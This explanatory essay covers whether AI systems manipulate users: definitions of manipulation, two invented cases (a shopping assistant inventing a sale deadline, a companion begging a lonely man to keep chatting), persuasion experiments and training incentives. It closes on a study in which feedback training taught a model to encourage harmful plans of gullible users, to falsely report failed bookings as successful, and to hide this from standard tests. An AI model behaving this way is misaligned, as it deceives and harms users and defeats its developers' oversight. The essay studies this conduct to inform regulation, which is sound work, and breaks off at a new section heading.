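# Can AI systems be built not to manipulate their users, and how should governments regulate it?

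## What counts as manipulation by an AI system?

Manipulation is influencing what a person believes or does by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason about the decision. Philosophers have studied it in advertising, medicine and politics, and lawyers have studied it in commerce. Researchers and legislators now apply the word to AI systems too, especially chatbots. Chatbots talk with people about what to buy, whom to vote for and how they feel, and can adjust every reply to what the person has just written. The word is hard to apply to them because most writers on manipulation had a human schemer in mind, and it is not obvious how similar to one a chatbot must be to count as manipulative.

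A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The developer then has people rate sample replies and trains the model further so that it is more likely to give the kinds of replies they approved. The same general-purpose AI model, one usable for many tasks, can be used for a tutor, a shop assistant and a customer-service desk. The company running each product writes a system prompt, a set of instructions for the model that the user usually does not see.

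Two invented cases illustrate the difficulties. In Case A, a seller pays for a shopping assistant on a retail site. The system prompt tells the model to sell the seller's washing machine but doesn't specify how. When a customer hesitates, the assistant writes that the discount ends tonight, although it has no end date. She buys the machine.

In Case B, a lonely man spends his evenings with an AI companion, a system designed for ongoing, human-like emotional interaction. When he types that he is going to bed, the companion replies that it will be miserable without him and begs him not to go yet, and he stays for another hour. Nobody instructed the companion to reply this way.

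### Persuasion and its neighbours

AI researchers commonly define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is one kind, and another is rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion by the fact that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. An assistant that compared a washing machine's price and running costs with those of its rivals would be persuading rationally, whoever paid for it.

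Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Most authors in this field treat it as one form of manipulation, since a manipulator can also work on someone's guilt or fear without causing false beliefs. True statements can also mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, imagine someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, prefer a sharper distinction, which they take from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. On this view, deception feeds false information into a judgement that otherwise works normally, while manipulation interferes with how the judgement works. That distinction is awkward to apply to Case A, because the invented deadline both gives the customer false information and hurries her past the comparison she might have made. This overlap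 is a good reason to treat deception as a form of manipulation.

Coercion is easier to distinguish from manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe coercion as constraining someone's options until only one course is rational. A robbery victim who hands over a wallet has reasoned well. Manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but interferes with how the person chooses among them.

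Nudging, a term from the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, means arranging the setting of a choice to steer it without removing any option. People have long disagreed about whether nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues judge them by whether the influence stays hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. By this test, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria putting the salad at eye level probably is. Defenders of nudges answer that something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies that passengers on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump his rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, every chatbot reply must have some tone and put some fact first, but that does not excuse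 choosing a tone in order to sell something.

In web design, a dark pattern is an interface that tricks or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. It is similar to a nudge but less benevolent. A typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start but hours to cancel. Case B is something like a conversational version, in which the user has trouble ending the chat.

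### Three philosophical accounts

For Susser and colleagues, manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This explains why people who discover the manipulation afterwards feel played. It also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are normally out in the open. AI researchers still use this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

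Some manipulation is visible to its target. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels dreadful and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, and they hold that manipulation strictly succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. But guilt made Janice cancel even though her father hid nothing from her. Klenk adds that, on their view, whether manipulation occurred depends on how alert the victim is. A car buyer who saw through a salesman's flattery would not have been manipulated, and the natural policy would be to train buyers rather than regulate salesmen.

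On Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by filling him with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this family of views the most influential, though he rejects it. Noggle's account covers many overt cases, since a guilt trip can be visible and still produce more guilt than the situation deserves. It does not easily cover pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone until the worn-out parent gives in has caused no false belief or unsuitable emotion. Under Noggle's newer version, the "Mistake Account" of 2025, pressure is manipulation when it brings the target to choose against their own better judgement.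 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince.

It also matters whose standards apply. Noggle's original version uses the influencer's own. Under that version, Janice's father is not manipulating her, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. If the standards are objective, someone has to decide how guilty a daughter should feel. The influencer's own standards are nearly useless for judging a chatbot, since it is doubtful that a chatbot has any.

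Klenk's own proposal defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. Someone manipulates if they want a person to do, think or feel something and choose a method of bringing it about without caring whether it reveals to the person any reasons for doing it. A salesman who is sure you have good reasons to buy the car still manipulates you if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it showed you those reasons. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators work hard.

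The indifference account handles both the teenager and the hidden persuader without requiring a judgment about anyone's emotions. Its weakness is that it covers too much. By Klenk's test, a job applicant who wears an unusually good suit to impress the panel is probably manipulating them, since the suit is weak evidence of how she will work. Much of ordinary commerce probably counts as manipulation too. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is wrong by definition, since parents manipulate small children all the time. His position is coherent, but regulators cannot use such a broad concept to decide what to forbid.

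Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary between it and innocent influence. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is good enough if it identifies the forms that deserve regulation. Researchers who want to test AI systems have mostly taken a similarly practical approach.

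### Definitions made for AI

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by a system's outputs, regardless of its state of mind. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making. The paper also lists features of a model that can contribute to persuasion. Some are crude, such as threats, fearmongering and false claims of expertise. Others are friendly, such as flattery, expressions of emotional dependence on the user, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A manipulative cue is an identifiable tactic in a reply, such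 as false urgency or an appeal to guilt.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the manipulative method itself, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a manipulated person believes or does something against their interest. A system might use sound arguments to talk someone into a healthier diet that ends in an eating disorder, which is outcome harm without process harm. It might also use invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting, which is process harm without outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process partly because outcomes depend so much on the person, whereas anyone can inspect the method by reading the conversation. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Legislators have put more weight on outcomes, and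 the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Most authors instead hold that it always or usually counts against an act, but that stronger considerations can outweigh it. In practice, manipulation is rarely easy to separate from rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

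Akbulut and colleagues measure a proxy for each kind of harm. Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often a system uses manipulative cues. Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much a system changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. They call this "persuasive" efficacy, which is sensible because a participant who changes her mind may have responded to a good argument that accompanied the manipulative cues.

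Carroll and colleagues offer four questions instead of a definition. Did the system have an incentive to influence people, meaning that doing so raised its reward in training? Did it act with intent? Was the influence covert? Did it do harm? They show that each question has problems. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Judging harm requires a baseline, and the obvious one, how the person was before, fails because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they read the news. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, would wrongly include software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster. That software is supposed to change what pupils believe, and they may well have asked for it.

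### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

The most disputed question is whether manipulation requires intent. Even for humans, requiring a conscious plan seems too strict. Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to want the other person to comply and to be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts. The gifts make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly their purpose, though Joan has no such conscious aim. Small children also manipulate people long before they can form elaborate intentions.

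The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps whichever raise sales. The algorithm may well settle on variations that everybody would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them. One answer is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Another is that it does, so the algorithm does not manipulate. Many will dislike both answers. Some philosophers compromise by speaking of manipulation in a looser sense, or of "manipulation-like" influence. Others blame the designer for taking too little care.

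Klenk's account seems well suited to AI systems because indifference requires no scheming. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* draws the relevant distinction between accidental and non-accidental influence. But the account may count too much as manipulation. In 2021 Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because most could not even grasp causes. If so, an honest AI tutor and the assistant in Case A would both be manipulating, and the word would no longer distinguish between them. Current language models can state reasons fluently, which makes Klenk's premise harder to defend, but this doesn't show that a model gives a reply because the reply reveals a reason.

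Carroll and colleagues propose a functional definition of intent, under which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status and does not absolve designers of responsibility. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose the customer in Case A replies that deadlines never bother her. If the assistant then claims that only one machine is left in stock, and reliably adapts in this way, the false deadline is unlikely to have been a mistake. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the same idea to the law to distinguish a systematic pattern from random misbehaviour. However, there is no agreed way to measure this kind of intent, and no agreed threshold.

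A purely behavioural definition, like that of El-Sayed and colleagues, is appealing because a tester can apply it to conversations without access to the model's inner workings and before anyone has come to harm. A company also cannot escape it by arguing that nobody intended the manipulation.

A behavioural definition has drawbacks. The words alone often don't show whether a message is manipulative. "The discount ends tonight" is manipulation in Case A but helpful information in a shop where it is true, and telling which requires the shop's price records. A list of suspect tactics will also catch influence that few people object to, such as graphic warnings about smoking, which frighten without informing. Requiring that the output degrade the person's decision-making can exclude those warnings, but then somebody has to judge what degrades a decision. The definition also treats a one-off reply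 and a consistent strategy alike, although only the strategy is likely to recur. These drawbacks seem tolerable for testing and prevention, but they are harder to accept when deciding whom to punish.

### Where the definitions disagree

| Account | Case A: the false deadline | Case B: the pleading companion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation, provided someone intended it | Not manipulation, unless a hidden motive is enough |
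| Faulty mental state | Manipulation: a false belief | Manipulation if guilt towards a program is out of place |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Manipulation: the deadline is a made-up reason | Manipulation: the plea works whether or not he has reason to stay |
| Behavioural definition | Manipulation: misrepresented information | Manipulation if the plea is likely to degrade his decision |
| Four questions | Covert; harm probably small; incentive and intent uncertain | Mostly open; harm, incentive and intent all uncertain |

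There is near agreement that Case A is manipulation, but not about who did the manipulating. The seller wanted sales, the retail site wrote a prompt that left the method open, and the model produced the lie. Carroll and colleagues' notion of incentive fits this case awkwardly, because they look for incentives in training, whereas the pressure to sell came later, through the system prompt.

The accounts disagree about Case B, because the man can see exactly what is going on. A defender of the hidden-influence view might say that the motive is still hidden, since he sees the plea but not that the company earns more when he stays. But then a notice explaining the business model would stop the plea from being manipulation without making it any easier to refuse. Carroll and colleagues reason that a person who knows about an influence and does not assent to it is coerced, not manipulated, but the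 man is not coerced either, since he can close the app whenever he likes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* more accurately treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes misleads, because a definition that requires covertness will miss emotional pressure that is plain to see.

It is less clear whether the companion deceives him. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so any display of them risks deception. The man may agree and still feel guilty. If El-Sayed and colleagues are right about what AI systems lack, his guilt is misplaced and Noggle's account applies.

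The harm is also hard to identify. One late night talking to an AI system is trivial, and the user may have enjoyed it. A year of such nights might leave him emotionally dependent on the system, meaning that he relies on it for emotional support to a degree that harms him, but no single conversation would show this. The law has yet to define emotional dependency precisely.

### Two senses of resistance

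Resisting manipulation could mean two things for an AI system. The first is that it does not manipulate users of its own accord. The companion in Case B fails this test because it pleaded without being told to. The second is that operators or other parties cannot easily get it to manipulate people. If the system prompt in Case A were changed to include an instruction to invent a deadline, the test would be whether the model refused.

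Case A in its original form lies somewhere between, because the operator supplies the goal and the method comes from the model. Akbulut and colleagues test both situations. In what they call explicit steering, the system prompt directs the model to use particular manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. In non-explicit steering, the model is given the covert goal and told not to deceive, but is not directed to use such cues. Even this does not quite test what a model does unasked, because the model has still been given a covert goal.

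The distinction affects who can fix the problem. The AI Act separates the provider, which develops or markets an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. In Case A the retail site is the deployer, and it can rewrite the prompt in a minute. Only whoever trains the model can change how it responds to a bad prompt, or stop it from pleading with users to stay when no prompt asked for that. Preventing one kind of manipulation does not prevent the other. A model with no tendency to manipulate might still do so whenever it is instructed to, and a model that refuses every such instruction might still plead with lonely users to stay because the people who rated its replies preferred warm ones.

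## How strongly can AI systems influence what people believe and do?

In experiments, a ten-minute text conversation with an AI system can shift people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, more than skilled human persuaders manage in the same format. Most of the shift disappears within months. There is much less evidence from outside experiments, and it suggests that few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot for ten minutes unless they are paid.

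Nearly all of this research measures efficacy, in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, and so leaves open whether the system manipulated anyone.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and rated the statement again. Across 707 issues, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, though participants could have left after two exchanges and still been paid.

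Post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, made the largest difference to how persuasive models were. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two differed only in their post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model selected the one it predicted would change the user's opinion most. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, went from about 6 points to about 9 and matched the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less than a point. The small model's result is more worrying because safeguards in large companies' products do nothing about a model that somebody else has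 retrained.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Each conversation used one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which relies on long and sympathetic listening, and recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values both did worse than the plain instruction. The number of factual claims probably explains these differences. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions.

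Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many had feared. Among models with identical post-training, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 1.8-point increase in persuasion. Computing power had no reliable relationship with persuasion among commercial models, whose makers post-train them in different and undisclosed ways. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* had already found that, for single written messages, the gains shrink as models grow.

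### Against adverts and human experts

Opinions about well-known candidates move less than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). More than 5,800 people took part, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful and factual (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

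In conversations focused on policy, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. A conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advert from recent presidential elections, according to Myers and Rosenbluth's *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (2025). About one in ten voters in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

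*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, who are stronger competition than adverts. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a typed conversation of about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary participants recruited online by 8.2.

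The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This improved their results by about a point, which could be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

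The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says rather than from any special rhetorical skill, which limits how far the result generalises. Speech leaves less room to say as much, and people may listen differently to a friend or a doctor than to a stranger. The rules also held the humans back somewhat, since they couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

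In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whatever made AI models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of human professionals, judged 81% of claims to be accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training would make about 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

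However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims, and a developer could perhaps reduce it without making the model much less persuasive.

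Companies have little commercial reason to make AI systems truthful if users can't tell when a claim is false, and apparently users can't. In the contest with human experts, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied. Instructing models to be truthful is not enough either. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), observe that the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments spread inaccuracies unevenly despite such instructions. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

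Whether making many claims is manipulation depends on why it persuades people. Hardly anybody can examine 37 claims in 14 minutes, as rational persuasion would require. Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible reasons why more claims persuade better, but they cannot tell from their data which are right. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener cares about. In either case, if the claims are true, this is rational persuasion. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Then, even if every claim is true, the system exploits a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues include in their definition of manipulation. The AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the slower human persuaders, which is mild evidence against this last explanation,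 because opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster.

### Strong influence without manipulation

Factual argument from a chatbot can leave people better informed. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still there two months later. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found something similar for election rumours, in an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election. They used AI-written material to prepare people for false claims, either in an article or in a conversation with a chatbot. Both formats reduced belief in the rumours, so the conversation was not essential. The reduction was still measurable when most of the voters answered again the week after the election.

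A chatbot can also inform voters without noticeably steering them. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums. Its users answered in-depth questions better than people with an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident. The chatbot had no clear effect on how they voted.

The technique is not safe in itself. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues published a preprint titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The same kind of conversation can reduce or increase belief in conspiracies, so nobody can tell from the size of an effect whether a system has manipulated people or helped them.

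### The dispute over personalisation

A common fear is that an AI system that knows your age, job and politics will find the argument that works on you. Early evidence seemed to support this. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported in 2024 that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to people's personality, politics and moral outlook. Then Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds of participants moving towards their opponent's view were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against humans without it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the odds were 22%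 higher, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

That comparison is between an AI with personal data and humans without it, so it mixes the effect of personalisation with any difference between AI and humans. Isolating personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The paper originally reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04), and the finding became well known. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew it in a September 2026 *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07. They still estimate that personal data raised the odds by 49%, but the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 128%.

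Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and tested three ways of personalising. One told the model what the participant thought about the issue and why, while the other two used such information and demographic data in training. Personalising increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

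After the correction, the two main results hardly conflict. An experiment with 50 debates per condition could easily miss an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, and Salvi and colleagues' interval includes an effect of that size. Some of the remaining difference may come from the format. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at each stage of the debate, where choosing the right argument probably matters more than in a conversation with room for dozens. Also, even an "unpersonalised" chatbot has some information about the user in a long conversation, since it can respond to whatever they type. The studies tested only short interactions, so they cannot show how much influence a system such as an AI companion could have after months of conversations with the same person.

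### From opinions to actions

Answering a survey takes little effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A seven-minute conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

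The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures added 23.7 points by letting the model combine everything, including stirring emotions, escalating commitments and getting people to anticipate regret. Some of these techniques are close to manipulative cues. A campaign that only gave information about the issue would have lost about a third of the effect. That is a real temptation to use the other techniques, but honest campaigners would still have most of the influence.

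Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. They based their correlations on only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relation between opinion and behaviour. But another finding supports their conclusion. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

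In the last of the experiments with human experts, AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers had to type, which probably suits them less than talking to people in person. It is also easier to give away a pound one has just received than to commit to a monthly direct debit.

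### Outside the laboratory

Much of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the shift remained some weeks after the conversations, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, which they had not registered in advance, five to ten months after the debates on policy. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children were no more generous than the control group when they received another pound four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them.

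A more basic problem is getting people's attention. Participants in all the main experiments had signed up for a study, most of them for the money. In two campaigns during the 2026 American midterms, where voters weren't paid to take part, few talked to a chatbot. CBS News reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with his chatbot. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group supporting Chris Taylor, who won Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, had a chatbot company text more than a million voters and got just over 10,000 conversations. There was no comparison group, so Taylor's large margin of victory isn't evidence that the chatbot helped.

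Suppose each of Parsi's 400 conversations shifted a voter by 4 points, about the largest shift reported from the American experiment. Averaged over everyone he texted, the shift would be roughly 0.07 points. The few who reply may be unusually engaged. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells such chatbots, told KERA News (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026) that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. He has an interest in saying so, and people who enjoy arguing with a campaign's chatbot may not be the ones whose votes could change.

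Two other studies suggest modest effects. *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* (Northeastern Global News) reports that ordinary text messages, without AI, raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by a quarter of a percentage point. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments, which estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Chatbots were as persuasive as traditional methods but harder to scale up.

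The field evidence so far shows that some voters will talk to a political chatbot at length, but not that the conversations change their votes, so it supports only a small part of the laboratory results. Randomised trials in real elections would be much more informative. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes one for Brazil's October 2026 elections, in which people who distrust electoral institutions talk with an AI on WhatsApp. The trial aims to reduce belief in conspiracies, so it will test a benign use of AI persuasion.

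People's limited attention protects them from chatbots that approach them uninvited. It gives much less protection to the hundreds of millions who choose to open a general-purpose chatbot every week, some of them to ask about politics. The experiments have a different gap for these users, because in nearly all of them the researchers told the model to persuade. The results show how much a system can influence people when instructed to, but not how often it would try without being told.

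## Why would an AI system manipulate people without being told to?

The most likely reason is that developers train AI systems to give replies that people approve of, and a manipulative reply sometimes wins more approval than an honest one. A developer that rewards a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings or long conversations also rewards flattery, false reassurance and guilt trips whenever they produce those results, even if nobody at the company wants the chatbot to manipulate people.

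Manipulation can also be deliberate. A company can design it into a product, for example by writing a companion character who hates being left alone, or an operator can order it in the system prompt. The conversations may look the same whether the manipulation was designed, ordered or unintended, so evidence that a product manipulates people often doesn't show why.

### How approval can reward manipulation

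A language model learns from text that includes many sales pitches and arguments between couples, so it can produce a guilt trip before anyone has rewarded it for one. Later training on rated replies affects how often it does so. The ratings often come from a preference model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Developers can also use ratings from the product's users.

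These ratings don't record why people approved. Someone may press thumbs-up because the advice was good, because it was flattering, or because they haven't yet found out it was false. People usually rate a reply before any harm from it appears, and they often can't see everything the system did (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

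Suppose an honest reply has a 0.6 chance of a thumbs-up from any user. A manipulative reply has a 0.9 chance with the 2% of users who are susceptible to it and a 0.3 chance with everyone else, who find it off-putting.

| What the system does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.312 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606 |

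Training for approval would quickly stop a system from manipulating every user. But manipulating only the susceptible users scores slightly better than being honest with everyone, so training favours it. The gain is the share of users who are susceptible multiplied by 0.3, which is positive even if that share is tiny. The same calculation applies if the numbers are the chance that a user sends another message.

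The developer would have trouble noticing the manipulation, because average approval rises by only 0.006, and detecting a difference that small takes roughly 100,000 ratings of each version. A developer who did detect the rise would see only a slightly more popular model. The training process gets a much clearer signal, because the manipulative reply scores 0.3 higher in conversations with susceptible users.

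All this assumes that the system can tell who is susceptible. Manipulating a susceptible user gains the system 0.3, but manipulating anyone else loses it 0.3, and there are 49 other users for every susceptible one. Even a system that recognised every susceptible user would do worse than an honest one if it misjudged more than one in 49 of the rest. A user who has told a chatbot about his loneliness and his faith in its advice may well have given it good enough cues, but someone who has typed one question about washing machines probably hasn't.

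### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces this behaviour. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

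The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, users gave good ratings when the model supported things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing, and it learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but users couldn't see the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. Training also made larger models from another family, Gemma-2, more harmful.

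The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of susceptible users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice. The targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Two remedies the researchers tried during training helped only partly.

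Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model intended harm. But it does suggest that asking a system whether it manipulates people is a poor way to find out.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. It shows how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how many real people would give that feedback. The researchers admit that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic. In their defence, they point to the 2% result, since it is plausible that a few real users reward bad advice. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human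 ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That study used outside evaluators, who are normally harder to target than users because the model has no information about them as individuals.

### The GPT-4o update

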